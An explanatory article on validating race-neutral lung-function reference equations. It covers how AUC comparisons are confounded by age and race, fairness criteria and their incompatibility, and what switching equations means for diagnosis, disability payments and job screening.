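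Taking race out of a reference equation puts information about race into the score. GLI-Global's scores could therefore be a worse measure of the lungs and still match the AUCs of an equation that includes race, because the information about race could make up the loss. Equal accuracy can seem like validation because taking a useful predictor out of a risk model normally makes the model less accurate. Adibi and Sadatsafavi read the 2024 comparison of eleven outcomes as showing that GLI-Global did not harm prediction but also did not improve it as people had hoped. Their argument is a reason not to treat the similar AUCs as validation.

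The bias favours the race-neutral equation when the group with smaller lung volumes also has worse outcomes for other reasons, as Black Americans do. It can also work against that equation. Asian Americans have smaller volumes on average than White Americans of the same age, sex and height, but lower death rates, so leaving that difference in the score would make the score's link with death look weaker.

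### An equation that expects the same of everybody

To demonstrate the problem, Adibi and Sadatsafavi scored people's FEV1 with GLI-2012, GLI-Global and a naive equation that predicts the same FEV1 for everybody, whatever their age, sex, height or race. The participants came from NHANES III and the 2007–2012 rounds of the survey, and each had smoked, had a respiratory diagnosis or reported respiratory symptoms. The study used death records up to the end of 2019.

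Suppose the naive equation predicts 3.1 litres for everyone, roughly what GLI-Global predicts for P. R., the firefighter with the cough. A man of 22 who is 184 cm tall should blow out about 4.8 litres. He could lose a third of that and still exceed the predicted value. A healthy woman of 80 who blows out 1.7 litres would be at 55% of her predicted value, and her doctor would look for disease.

The table gives the AUCs, with 95% intervals of ±0.01 to ±0.03. The data on deaths come from NHANES III, and those on the other outcomes come from the later rounds.

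| Outcome | GLI-2012 | GLI-Global | Naive equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 10 years | 0.604 | 0.640 | 0.787 |
| Death within 20 years | 0.610 | 0.642 | 0.788 |
| Death within 30 years | 0.568 | 0.592 | 0.747 |
| Medical visit for wheezing in past year | 0.525 | 0.520 | 0.565 |
| Overnight hospital stay in past year | 0.560 | 0.568 | 0.597 |
| Breathlessness on exertion | 0.643 | 0.649 | 0.653 |
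| Wheezing in past year | 0.599 | 0.605 | 0.597 |
| Cough for over 3 months in past year | 0.573 | 0.568 | 0.560 |
| Dry cough at night in past year | 0.515 | 0.522 | 0.562 |
| Phlegm for over 3 months in past year | 0.591 | 0.592 | 0.583 |

The naive equation has the highest AUC in seven of the ten rows, and its intervals for death are far from those of the other equations. Adibi and Sadatsafavi conclude that anyone who judged by prediction accuracy would have to recommend it.

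For wheezing, long-lasting cough and phlegm, the naive equation has the lowest AUC of the three, but it is at most 0.013 behind the best equation for each symptom. So even for symptoms that come from the airways, an equation that misjudges large numbers of healthy people ranks only about one more pair of people in a hundred incorrectly. The differences between GLI-2012 and GLI-Global in the 2024 comparison were about the same size. They are good evidence that the switch had little effect on prediction, but a reference equation can evidently be badly wrong about what is normal and still predict almost as well.

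In Adibi and Sadatsafavi's analysis, GLI-Global predicted death better than GLI-2012, though they describe it as "non-inferior". Its AUC was 0.036 higher for death within ten years, and the two intervals did not overlap for death within 20 years. The 2024 comparison also used NHANES III and found an AUC of 0.620 for ten-year death with both equations, though its intervals were much wider and it did not restrict the analysis to people with a smoking history, a diagnosis or symptoms. The apparent benefit of removing race seems to depend considerably on whom researchers include and how they analyse the data.

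### Why the naive equation predicts death so well

If every patient has the same predicted value, and the same L and S in the z-score formula, ranking patients by z-score gives the same order as ranking them by litres, which puts old people near the bottom.

Age alone can produce an AUC of this size. In a hypothetical group of 200 people, 100 are aged 30 and blow out 4 litres, and 100 are aged 75 and blow out 2.3 litres, both normal for their age. Over the next ten years, 2 of the younger people and 40 of the older people die, all from causes unrelated to breathing. Ranking everyone by litres gives an AUC of 0.79. A z-score that accounts for age would be zero for everyone and have an AUC of 0.5, which is correct here because lung function does not affect who dies.

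The published AUCs also suggest that removing race contributed little to the naive equation's success. Replacing GLI-2012 with GLI-Global, which omits race, raises the AUC for ten-year death by 0.036. Replacing GLI-Global with the naive equation, which also omits age, sex and height, raises it by another 0.147. About 80% of the total rise therefore comes from the second step, where neither equation includes race.

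The experiment refutes the general rule that a higher AUC for death means a more valid reference equation, because the naive equation has a higher AUC than GLI-Global and is plainly not more valid. But the experiment doesn't measure how much race confounds the comparison between GLI-2012 and GLI-Global, because it changes so much else at once. Confounding from age is bound to be very large when the outcome is death and participants range from young adults to people in their eighties, and confounding from race could be far smaller.

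A more direct test would keep age, sex and height in the equation and make only the race term absurd, for example by setting a higher expected FEV1 for Black patients than for otherwise similar White patients. Nobody believes that such an equation describes healthy lungs. If it predicted death better than GLI-Global, researchers would know that its higher AUC came from information about race.

Even the 0.036 rise is hard to attribute to race. The AUCs are unadjusted, and the Black participants in NHANES III were younger on average. If that meant a smaller proportion of them died than of White participants, lowering their scores would reduce the AUC. The rise would then have to come from another difference between the two equations, such as how each handles age. AUCs within each racial group would help to settle this, but Adibi and Sadatsafavi do not report them.

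### Other scores that leave age in

Lung researchers had encountered the effect of age before, while looking for better ways to express FEV1. One alternative to the z-score divides FEV1 by the square or cube of the patient's height. Another, FEV1Q, divides FEV1 by 0.5 litres for men and 0.4 litres for women, roughly the lowest values researchers see in adults of each sex. It measures how far a patient is above that minimum rather than how far he is from his predicted value. P. R.'s 2.26 litres gives an FEV1Q of 4.5. Like the naive equation, these alternatives leave out age, the omission that matters most for predicting death.

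Bhatta, Leivseth and colleagues (2021), in *Spirometric Classifications of Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease Severity as Predictive Markers*, compared them in 890 Norwegians aged 40 and over with COPD, of whom 146 died within five years. Russell, Kang and Kempker (2025), in *An updated comparison of standard and novel FEV1 indices' association*, did the same in 12,994 adults from NHANES 2007–2012, of whom 971 had died by the end of 2019. Bhatta and colleagues calculated z-scores with GLI-2012, while Russell and colleagues used the averaged GLI-2012 equation for everyone.

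| Measure | AUC, Norway | C, NHANES, unadjusted | C, NHANES, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEV1 z-score | 0.588 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| FEV1, percent of predicted | 0.645 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| FEV1 in litres | not reported | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| FEV1 ÷ height squared | 0.689 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| FEV1 ÷ height cubed | 0.693 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| FEV1Q | 0.702 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

In both studies, measures that leave age in the score predict death better than those that remove it. Race can't explain this in the NHANES data, because none of the six measures uses race. Race is also unlikely to explain it in a Norwegian county in the 1990s.

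The NHANES column also helps separate the effect of ignoring age from the effects of ignoring sex and height. Litres alone, which is in effect the naive equation, has a C statistic of 0.71. Accounting for either height or sex raises it to 0.75 or 0.76. Ignoring sex and height therefore makes prediction worse, which suggests that the naive equation succeeds because it ignores age.

In the Norwegian study, FEV1Q was not clearly better than percent of predicted at predicting respiratory death, the outcome closest to what the test measures. But there were only 30 such deaths, and FEV1Q was better at predicting hospital admissions with COPD, so its advantage was not limited to deaths from other causes.

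Miller has been comparing these measures by how well they predict survival since long before the dispute over race. In *A new staging strategy for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease*, Miller, Pedersen and Dirksen (2007) tested FEV1 divided by height squared in 1,095 patients followed for 15 years. In *New concepts for expressing forced expiratory volume in 1 s*, Miller and Pedersen (2010) proposed FEV1Q because it best predicted death from any cause among nearly 27,000 patients and healthy people. Miller's later objection, that most differences in mortality have nothing to do with the lungs, also applies to this evidence if one substitutes age for race.

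### Adjusting for age

People who favour outcome validation can reply to the naive equation that age is a known confounder, so researchers should adjust for it, and a comparison that doesn't is a bad one. Miller's own group took this precaution in *Improved survival prediction from lung function data in a large population sample* (Miller, Pedersen and colleagues, 2009), which included age as a possible predictor, alongside FEV1, when modelling 25 years of survival in 13,900 people in Copenhagen. *A cohort study of forced vital capacity, airway obstruction, and survival* left FVC in litres and added age, smoking, height and weight to separate models for men and women.

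When Russell and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and smoking (last column of the table), every measure had a C statistic of 0.81, and the measures that ignore age lost their advantage. They also lost it on the hazard ratio, which here is the death rate in the tenth of participants with the worst scores divided by the rate in the tenth with the best. The ratio fell from 17.5 to 2.7 for FEV1Q and from 5.6 to 3.5 for the z-score, which left FEV1Q nominally behind, although the intervals overlap.

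Some evidence counts against this view. In Miller and Pedersen's data, the worst tenth by FEV1Q had a hazard ratio of 18.8 when FEV1Q was used alone and 6.9 in a model with other predictors. For percent of predicted, the hazard ratios were 6.1 and 4.1. Adjusting for the other predictors removed most of FEV1Q's lead but not all of it, so some of its accuracy may reflect a better description of the lungs.

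Lung function also predicts death within a group of old people. *Respiratory function and its predictive value for health related outcomes* reports that, in a Belgian cohort of very old adults, those in the lowest quarter for FEV1 over height cubed died at almost twice the rate of the others after adjustment (hazard ratio 1.96, interval 1.42 to 2.69). Age explains much, but not all, of why lung function in litres predicts death.

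The reply is at least partly right about the naive equation. Adjusting for age would probably remove that equation's lead over GLI-Global, but the two may then only tie. In Russell's adjusted models, FEV1 in litres, with no reference equation, does exactly as well as a z-score. A test that ranks a plainly wrong equation level with a serious one doesn't help in choosing between them, though it is better than one that ranks the wrong equation higher.

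The tie is largely due to how these models work. A survival model that contains FEV1 together with age, sex and height can learn much the same correction that a reference equation applies, so it makes little difference whether researchers give it FEV1 in litres or an already corrected score. Russell and colleagues note that adjusting a z-score for age and sex seems redundant because the z-score already accounts for them, but that leaving out the adjustment risks confounding in measures that don't account for them. They published both analyses without saying which is more valid.

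Race creates the same difficulty. The race term in GLI-2012 raises every African American man's percent of predicted by a factor of about 1.18, whatever his age and height. If researchers add race to the survival model, the model's race coefficient can offset that factor, and race-specific and race-neutral scores will predict about equally well whichever is right. If they leave race out, the race-neutral score may gain accuracy from other factors correlated with race. In either case, the C statistic of the whole model cannot show which equation is better.

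### Confounder or part of the disease?

In *FEV1Q*, Balasubramanian, Wise and colleagues (2024) gave up predicted values altogether. McCormack and Miller, who had been on opposite sides in 2022, both co-wrote it. The paper used data on 7,182 people from NHANES III and 7,149 Americans referred for lung transplants, all of them Black or White. In both datasets, the lowest FEV1 values, at the first percentile, differed by no more than 0.01 litres between Black and White people. A score that compares a person's FEV1 with these lowest values therefore needs no race term, and nobody has to decide what FEV1 a healthy Black or White person should have.

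They also analysed Black and White people separately, which largely answers Miller's 2022 objection. A difference in death rates between the groups cannot improve a C statistic calculated within one group. FEV1Q had the highest C statistic in both groups. After adjustment for age, sex, height, smoking and income, a lower FEV1Q was still associated with a higher death rate, and race neither confounded nor altered the association.

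Analysing the groups separately does not adjust for age, because each group contains old and young people and FEV1Q gives the older ones lower scores. Unless all the models used to calculate the C statistics included age, FEV1Q's advantage over the z-score could come from age, as with the naive equation.

Whether that would be a fault depends on what the doctor wants to know. Bhatta and colleagues suggest that the severity of COPD has more to do with a patient's distance from the "bottom line" than from a predicted value. Someone with little air to spare is in danger from pneumonia whether he lost the rest to smoking or to old age. If they are right, leaving out the volume that people lose as they age makes a measure of their danger worse. Bhatta and colleagues deliberately left their AUCs unadjusted because doctors do not explicitly take other factors into account when they grade the disease.

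P. R., who has sarcoidosis at 50, has an FEV1Q of 4.5, and the healthy woman of 80 who blows out 1.7 litres has an FEV1Q of 4.3. The similar numbers may be a fair rough guide to how much breathing capacity each has in reserve. But for a diagnosis, a doctor needs to know that he is ill and she is not, which requires comparing each of them with a healthy person of the same age.

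## The view that outcomes matter but ranking is the wrong summary

P. R.'s doctor needs to know how likely he is to be ill, given his score, and whether that risk is high enough to send him to a specialist. She can't learn either from the AUC, which measures only how well the score ranks patients. Some researchers therefore still test reference equations against clinical outcomes, but they examine whether people with the same score face the same risk whatever their race, and what happens to people when doctors, employers and insurers act on the score.

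This view overlaps with the case for outcome validation, because McCormack and colleagues were already asking the first question when they compared death rates at the same z-score. The two views differ on what passing that test justifies. An equation can give equal risk at equal scores and still be the wrong one for screening job applicants, and a theorem from machine learning research explains why.

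### Three conditions a score can meet

Adibi and Sadatsafavi apply three definitions of fairness from that research to lung-function scores. Each definition relates the score, the patient's race and the outcome.

Independence means that the score has the same distribution in every racial group. GLI-2012 comes close to this by design. About 5% of healthy Black men and 5% of healthy White men fall below its lower limit of normal, so a fire service that used this limit on healthy applicants would turn away about the same share of each.

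Separation means that, among people who had the same outcome, the score has the same distribution in each group. At any cut-off, the test then misses the same share of cases in each group and wrongly flags the same share of people who don't have the outcome. For example, if 40% of the White patients who died within ten years had scored below the cut-off, so would 40% of the Black patients who died in that time, and the shares would also match among survivors. Researchers can check this only after they know who died. Adibi and Sadatsafavi consider separation useful for auditing a test but of limited immediate use in the clinic.

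Sufficiency is the equal-risk condition that McCormack and colleagues tested. If a score meets this condition, a doctor who knows that a man scored −1.8 can't estimate his risk any better by also knowing his race.

### Why a score cannot meet all three

Suppose researchers test 1,000 White and 1,000 Black people with a single equation and follow them for ten years. In both groups, people with a low score have a 30% risk of death and everyone else has a 5% risk, so the test meets sufficiency.

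| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| People with a low score | 100 | 400 |
| Deaths among them | 30 (30%) | 120 (30%) |
| Deaths among everyone else | 45 (5%) | 30 (5%) |
| All deaths | 75 | 150 |
| Share of those who died who had a low score | 40% | 80% |
| Share of survivors who had a low score | 8% | 33% |

The test fails independence, because four times as many Black people as White people have low scores. It also fails separation, because it flagged 80% of the Black people who died but only 40% of the White people who died, and it wrongly flagged a third of the Black survivors.

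Now suppose a race adjustment restores independence, so that only 100 people in each group have a low score. If a low score still meant a 30% risk and any other score 5%, 75 Black people would die. But 150 die, so at one score or the other the risk must be higher for Black people than for White people. This is true whenever the two groups' death rates differ, because a group's death rate is the average of the risks at its members' scores. Two groups with the same scores and the same risk at each score would die at the same rate.

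Separation and sufficiency conflict for a similar reason. Before the test, the odds of death are 75 to 925 for a White person and 150 to 850 for a Black person, about 2.2 times as high. A score multiplies those odds by how many times as common it is among people who die as among people who survive. Under separation that multiplier is the same in both groups, so at any score the odds for a Black person are still about 2.2 times as high.

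The general result, called the impossibility theorem, is that if two groups have different death rates, a score that predicts death imperfectly can meet at most one of the three conditions exactly. The conflict becomes milder as the death rates get closer and disappears if they are equal.

Adibi and Sadatsafavi trace the theorem to work that followed a dispute over COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. They checked seven documents in which medical societies discussed revising race-based formulas, and none cited this research or used its terms. They believe the societies could have foreseen that an equation suited to the clinic would have unequal effects elsewhere.

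### How a race-neutral equation gives scores that differ by race

Among people of the same age, sex and height, GLI-Global's predicted volume meets independence, but its z-scores do not, because they still reflect the average difference in measured volume between groups.

GLI-2012 predicts a volume of 2.84 litres for a typical healthy man of P. R.'s age and height if he is Black and 3.33 litres if he is White. GLI-Global predicts 3.10 litres for both, which gives them z-scores of roughly −0.6 and +0.5. Two men who are each typical of the healthy volunteers in their own group therefore differ by about one standard deviation.

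### Does race still predict death once lung function is known?

To test sufficiency, researchers put lung function and race into the same survival model. If race still predicts death, people of different races with the same lung function have different risks. The usual measure is the hazard ratio, which here is the death rate among Black participants divided by the rate among comparable White participants.

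Burney and Hooper (2012), in *The use of ethnically specific norms for ventilatory function*, used data from a heart disease study that tested adults in four American communities from 1986 and followed them to the end of 2002. After adjusting for possible confounders, they found that FVC was 0.68 litres lower in African American men than in White men, and 0.41 litres lower in African American women than in White women. But among people of the same age, height and FVC in litres, the hazard ratio was 1.24 for men (interval 0.91 to 1.69) and 0.96 for women (0.66 to 1.38). They concluded that doctors should not use ethnic norms when judging a patient's prognosis.

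The result for women is close to equality, but the interval for men also includes a death rate 69% higher among African Americans. Elmaleh-Sachs reproduces a graph from the same pair's work in which Black men scored with a single equation died at a higher rate than White men with the same score. All participants from one of the four communities were Black, which makes it harder to separate the effects of race and place.

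In *Prognostic implications of differences in forced vital capacity* (2021), Gaffney, McCormick and colleagues repeated the test on a national sample of 5,294 White and 3,743 Black adults from NHANES III. They counted deaths until the end of 2015, at least 21 years after the spirometry. They fitted twelve models, pairing each of four ways of accounting for FVC with each of three sets of other variables. The table gives the hazard ratios with their 95% intervals. The models with FVC in litres also include height.

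| FVC in the model | Adjusted for age and sex | Also smoking, body mass index and illnesses | Also income and education |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.46 (1.29–1.65) | 1.23 (1.10–1.37) | 1.08 (0.95–1.21) |
| Litres | 1.03 (0.91–1.16) | 1.00 (0.90–1.12) | 0.91 (0.80–1.02) |
| Percent of predicted, White equation for all | 1.05 (0.93–1.18) | 1.02 (0.92–1.13) | 0.92 (0.82–1.03) |
| Percent of predicted, race-specific equations | 1.52 (1.35–1.70) | 1.32 (1.18–1.47) | 1.15 (1.03–1.29) |

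In the first column, Black participants died at a 46% higher rate than White participants of the same age and sex. Adjusting for FVC in litres, or as a percentage of the White prediction, almost removes the difference, but adjusting for the race-specific percentage does not reduce it at all. This is the conflict between independence and sufficiency in real data. The race-specific percentage averaged 101% among Black participants and 98% among White participants, so it makes the group with the higher death rate look slightly healthier and cannot account for the difference.

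The last column is less favourable to the single equation. Income, education and existing illnesses account for most of the difference in death rates without any lung test. When the model includes them, race-specific scores still understate the risk of Black participants, but the White equation seems to overstate it by 8%, although the interval includes zero error. Gaffney and colleagues treat these models as a sensitivity analysis, because adjusting for income may remove some of the harm caused by discrimination from the estimate.

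So the answer depends on what else the doctor knows. If she knows only the patient's age, sex and spirometry, the first column applies and the single equation is much better. If she has already accounted for his smoking, diabetes and poverty, the advantage is smaller. Whether equal scores mean equal risk depends on the setting and the other information used, so researchers who report equal risk at equal scores should specify both.

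Gaffney and colleagues suggest that low lung function may be a general marker of hardship, and they do not conclude that small lungs caused the extra deaths. Neither the equal-risk test nor the AUC can rule out the hardship explanation.

Related research outside the United States includes *A cohort study of forced vital capacity, airway obstruction, and survival*, which covered 9,927 people at 16 sites in several countries, of whom 1,120 died. Men with an FVC one standard deviation higher had a 44% lower death rate, and women a 28% lower one, with little evidence that these associations truly differed between regions. But the study compared people within each site, so it shows that a lower FVC is associated with a higher death rate in many places, not that a given FVC carries the same risk in all of them.

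### People who fall between two limits

Ekström and Mannino (2022), in *Race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis*, came closer to the decision a doctor faces by examining what happened to people whose classification depends on the equation. They used data on 14,123 adults from the 2007–2012 rounds of NHANES, with deaths recorded through 2015. GLI-2012's White equation classified 37% of Black participants as below the lower limit of normal for FEV1, and its Black equation classified 9% that way. So 28% of Black participants were abnormal by the White equation but normal by the Black one.

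This middle group died at 1.87 times the rate of Black participants above both limits (interval 1.42 to 2.46). Its members aged 40 and over were also more likely to be short of breath when they hurried or walked up a slight hill (ratio 1.48, interval 1.13 to 1.94). Black and White participants above the White limit had similarly good outcomes. Ekström and Mannino conclude that race-specific equations may wrongly classify Black people as normal.

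In the same study, after adjustment for age, sex and body mass index, the C statistic for death was 0.77 whether the model used race-specific limits or the White limit for everyone. Both models classified breathlessness correctly in 71% of people. From these summaries alone, a reader would have no reason to think the choice of limit mattered to the 28% of Black participants who fell between the two limits.

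But the comparison is weaker evidence of misclassification than it looks. The middle group had lower lung function than the group above both limits, so it would probably have had worse outcomes wherever the correct limit lay. White people just above the White limit probably die more often than White people far above it, and doctors still call them normal. A stricter test would compare Black people in the middle group with White people at the same race-specific z-score. The NHANES III studies come closer to this, and they support Ekström and Mannino.

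### What changes at a threshold

The 2024 comparison of eleven outcomes found almost equal C statistics for GLI-2012 and GLI-Global, yet it estimated that changing the equation could change how the breathing of 12.5 million Americans is classified. Most of the changes concern nonobstructive impairment, a low FEV1 or FVC with a normal ratio between them. This can be a sign of stiff or scarred lungs, weak breathing muscles or early airway disease, and doctors often order further tests when they find it.

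Under GLI-Global, the number of Black Americans with this finding rises by 141%, or 2.34 million people. Among White Americans it falls by 69%, or 5.37 million people. Across all groups, about 2.5 million people gain the finding and 7.2 million lose it.

Both results can be true because the C statistic averages over every possible cut-off, while a doctor uses one. For men of P. R.'s age and height, GLI-Global's lower limit is about 2.33 litres. If GLI-2012 describes healthy men correctly, about 11% of healthy Black men and 1.4% of healthy White men blow out less than that. GLI-2012's separate limits would flag 5% of each group. Switching to GLI-Global therefore works like raising the old cut-off for Black men and lowering it for White men.

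A stricter cutoff for normal lung function flags more people who are ill and more who are not. The 2024 comparison found this pattern at the lower limit of normal for most outcomes. GLI-Global raised both true positives and false positives among Black participants and lowered both among White and Hispanic participants. These changes roughly offset each other in the C statistic, but they affect different people. A Black man with early sarcoidosis may get a diagnosis sooner, a healthy Black man may have scans he does not need, and a White man in the early stages of a similar disease may get a normal result.

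Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose that missing a case of lung disease does nine times as much harm as testing a healthy person needlessly. A doctor should then order tests for anyone whose chance of disease is above 10%. One cut-off score marks that 10% for everybody if equal scores carry equal risk. Otherwise, a cut-off that is right for White patients might leave Black patients with a 15% risk untested. This argument about decisions is the best one for making sufficiency the standard in the clinic, and comparing AUCs can't provide it.

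Ranking patients by risk does not show where the cut-off should be. Nobody chose the 5th percentile by weighing missed disease against needless tests, and the studies above measured the risk of death, not the chance of finding a treatable disease. Ekström and Mannino's results show how much the choice of cut-off matters. In the whole population, people below the White limit died at 2.6 times the rate of people above it. The ratio was 2.8 for the averaged GLI-2012 limit and 3.5 for the Black limit, which is the lowest and picks out the fewest and sickest people. The White limit finds more people with milder problems, which Ekström and Mannino regard as an advantage because treatment may help more at that stage.

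They also warn that it could label almost 40% of Black adults as having reduced lung function, and that many of them may have no underlying lung disease. Gaffney and colleagues found a similar proportion using FVC, and they expect few of these people to have an identifiable restrictive disease, which prevents the lungs from filling properly. They write that such a reclassification "should not be undertaken lightly".

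Doctors also use the limit to decide that a patient needs no more tests. Current guidelines let them rule out restriction if the FVC is normal, based on a single study in which 97.6% of patients with a normal FVC had no restriction. *A normal forced vital capacity does not reliably or equitably exclude restriction* (2025) points out that this study covered fewer than 2,000 tests at one laboratory, included only White patients and used race-specific equations. The 97.6% describes risk at a given result, so it may not hold for another group or another equation.

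### When a lower score helps and when it harms

A lower score can bring treatment or money, and it can also cost someone an operation or a job.

Lung-cancer surgery is the clearest case in which a patient may be denied treatment because of a low score. A surgeon who removes part of a lung needs to know whether the patient can manage with what is left. In an interview with HCPLive (2026), the physician Nicole Ramsey described an experiment in which surgeons read about a hypothetical patient and decided whether to recommend removing a lobe of the lung. They were less likely to recommend it when the spirometry results came from a race-neutral equation. Ramsey, who favours race-neutral equations, called this a counterargument to using them. She added that nobody knows whether the patients whom surgeons turned down would have done badly after surgery.

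A lower score protects patients from a dangerous operation if they would have done badly, but denies them the chance of a cure if they would have recovered as well as other patients. Studies of death over ten or twenty years cannot settle this, because the surgeon needs to compare the risk of death or severe breathlessness after the operation with the risk of leaving the cancer in place. An equation that meets sufficiency for long-term survival could still fail it for surgical complications.

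A lower score helps a person seeking disability pay. The US Department of Veterans Affairs rates lung disability partly by percent of predicted FEV1. A result between 71% and 80% earns a 10% disability rating, and one between 56% and 70% earns 30%. The 2024 comparison estimated that using GLI-Global would raise annual payments to Black veterans by $1.10 billion, or 17%, and lower payments to White veterans by $0.52 billion, or about 1%. About 216,000 Black veterans would receive more, most of them about $2,000 to $4,000 a year, and 3% of them $27,600.

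The thoracic society's recommendation does not by itself change these payments, because other bodies write the rules. In Mass General Brigham's *Efforts underway to end race based lung function assessments*, Nirav Bhakta recalls that soon after his group recommended dropping race, it realized that disability evaluations also needed attention. The group has since worked with the American Medical Association on proposed changes to those evaluations.

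Both effects occur in employment. *U.S. Occupational Historical Perspective on Race and Lung Function* (Townsend and Cowl, 2022) reviews the public hearings that preceded the 1978 cotton dust standard. The medical director of Burlington Industries, a textile company, had examined the applicants it rejected because of lung tests. Black people made up 35% of applicants and 80% of those rejected, so a Black applicant was about seven times as likely to fail as other applicants. Nearly all the reference values came from White men. Townsend and Cowl fear that dropping race without a valid substitute would bring back that kind of exclusion.

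Firefighting may be a modern example. The 2024 comparison applied the fire service's guideline to American adults who work with dust or fumes. Under GLI-Global, disqualifications nearly doubled among Black adults and fell by a quarter among White adults. About 754,000 Black adults could lose eligibility and 1.27 million White adults could gain it. Most of these people will never apply to be firefighters, so the relative changes are more informative than the totals.

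A lower score can protect a worker who is already in a hazardous job. Gaffney and colleagues give the example of coal miners. Federal rules require employers to monitor miners' lung function with race-specific equations, so a Black miner has to lose more lung function than a White miner of the same age and height before the rules entitle him to a warning or a transfer away from the dust.

Adibi and Sadatsafavi conclude that sufficiency seems appropriate for clinical care, and that a race adjustment, which gives independence, preserves equal opportunity in job screening. The theorem shows that one score can't satisfy both sufficiency and independence while death rates differ between races. Using one equation for clinical care and another for job screening would avoid the conflict, but the same man would then have two z-scores from one breath, and a clinic might call him ill while an employer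 called him fit. Keeping one equation and lowering the pass mark for jobs would admit more Black and White applicants, but their pass rates would still differ.

Equal pass rates are also a questionable aim if the test identifies people whom the work would harm, and if it does not, there is little reason to use it to exclude anyone. Long-term survival in the general population and percent of predicted are both poor evidence of whether the test identifies these people. Under GLI-Global, a tall man of 22 with 3.3 litres fails the fire service's 70% rule, while a man of P. R.'s age and height passes with 2.2 litres.

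## Where a difference in AUC comes from

In the five-patient hand count of the AUC, only one pair was in the wrong order. The patient who died had a z-score of −1.0, and the survivor had a lower score of −1.6.

Suppose group B contains the patient who died with a score of −1.0 and the survivor with a score of +0.5, and group A contains the other three patients. A new equation lowers every score in group B by 0.8. The patient who died now scores −1.8, below the survivor at −1.6, and the AUC rises from 0.83 to 1.0, although neither the patients' lungs nor the order within each group has changed. If the survivor at −1.6 had been in B and the patient who died at −1.0 in A, the same shift would have left them in the wrong order and further apart.

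Switching from GLI-2012 to GLI-Global has mostly this kind of effect on the scores of Black and White patients.

### Pairs within a group and pairs across groups

Statisticians call a person who had the outcome a case and a person who did not a control. With two groups there are four kinds of pair, because the case and the control can each come from A or B. The pooled AUC, which ignores group, is an average over all four:

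AUC = sum over all g and h of P(g | case) × P(h | control) × AUC(g, h)

P(g | case) is the share of cases in group g, and P(h | control) is the share of controls in group h. AUC(g, h) is the chance that a random case from g scores worse than a random control from h. The formula follows from considering which groups a random case and a random control come from. Kallus and Zhou (2019) give it for any number of groups in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, and *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on machine learning in medicine, gives it for two.

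A model can have a high pooled AUC but a low AUC within one group. In *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, Sudjianto and Liu (2025) give an example with six people in two groups. The score ranks eight of the nine pairs correctly, for a pooled AUC of 0.89. But one group has only two pairs made up of its own members, and the score ranks one of them incorrectly, so the AUC within that group is 0.5, no better than chance.

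If two equations differ only by a group shift, they rank people identically within each group. Their within-group AUCs are therefore equal, so any difference in the pooled AUC comes from pairs with one person from each group.

The MESA comparison was close to this, because its two equations have the same age and height terms but different race coefficients. The two percent-predicted values rank people of the same race and sex in exactly the same order, so the small differences in the C statistic came almost entirely from how each equation ranked people of different races against each other. GLI-Global was fitted anew to the data, so its ranking within a group can also differ slightly from that of GLI-2012.

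The difference in AUC also depends on the dataset's racial makeup. In the UK Biobank, where 95% of participants were White, about nine pairs in ten consist of two White people, and no race adjustment can change which of the two ranks higher.

### An invented example with two groups

In this invented example, groups A and B are the same size, and 10% of A and 20% of B have the outcome. In each group, the scores of cases and of controls follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 1, and cases score 0.5 lower than controls on average. With a race-specific equation, the controls in A and B have the same average score. Switching to a race-neutral equation lowers every score in B by 0.6.

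Within either group, a random control scores 0.5 higher on average than a random case, and the difference has a standard deviation of √2. The case therefore scores lower with probability 0.638, the share of a standard normal curve below 0.5 ÷ √2. This probability is the AUC within each group under both equations.

Two thirds of the cases come from B, but only 47% of the controls do. The table shows what happens to 1,000 random pairs.

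| Case from | Control from | Pairs | In the right order, no shift | In the right order, B lowered by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 176 | 113 | 113 |
| B | B | 314 | 200 | 200 |
| B | A | 353 | 225 | 276 |
| A | B | 157 | 100 | 74 |
| All | All | 1,000 | 638 | 663 |

Lowering B's values corrects the order of 51 pairs in which the case is from B and the control is from A, but misorders 26 in which the case is from A and the control is from B. The AUC rises from 0.638 to 0.663 because B has more of the cases, which makes the first kind of pair more than twice as common as the second.

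If both groups had the same outcome rate, gaining and losing pairs would be equally common, and the same shift would lower the AUC to 0.632. If the rates were swapped, so that 20% of A and 10% of B had the outcome, the shift would lower the AUC to 0.602. The scores predict the outcome equally well within each group in all three versions.

Group membership is a weak predictor here. A score based only on whether a person was in A or B, with B counted as worse, would have an AUC of 0.598. The shift adds some information about group membership to the lung-function score.

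*Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Janes, Longton and Pepe, 2009) reports the same pattern in simulated data from two study centres. The test was equally accurate at both, but one tended to record higher results. Pooling the data made the test look more accurate than it was when 83% of people at the centre with higher readings had the disease, against 36% at the other, and less accurate than it was when half the people at each centre had the disease.

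The gap in outcomes need not be large. In the invented example, a shift of 0.6 raises the AUC if the odds of the outcome are at least 16% higher in B than in A. The size of the gain also depends on the mix of people. If B made up a tenth of the sample instead of half, the same shift would raise the AUC to only 0.650. Two research teams could therefore compare the same pair of equations correctly and report gains of 0.012 and 0.025 because one had recruited fewer people from B.

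### The shift with the highest AUC

If a shift of 0.6 helps, a larger one may help more. The last column of this table gives the odds of the outcome for a person in B divided by the odds for a person in A with the same score.

| B lowered by | AUC | Odds in B relative to A at the same score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.638 | 2.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.663 | 1.67 |
| 1.62 | 0.676 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.669 | 0.50 |
| Enough to put all of B below all of A | 0.666 | no shared scores |

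The AUC peaks at a shift of 1.62, which is also where the scores meet sufficiency, or equal risk at equal scores.

To see why sufficiency holds there, start with the odds before the test, which are 1 to 4 in B and 1 to 9 in A, or 2.25 times as high in B. Within each group, a score one point lower multiplies the odds by e^0.5, or 1.65, because the two normal curves have the same width and their averages are 0.5 apart. The shift has to be large enough for this effect to account for the whole factor of 2.25:

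shift = ln(2.25) ÷ 0.5 = 1.62

The AUC peaks where a further small shift would misrank as many pairs as it corrected. For normal curves, this happens when e^(0.5 × shift) equals the ratio of pairs with a case from B and a control from A to pairs with a case from A and a control from B. That ratio is 353 to 157, or 2.25 again, so the solution is the same.

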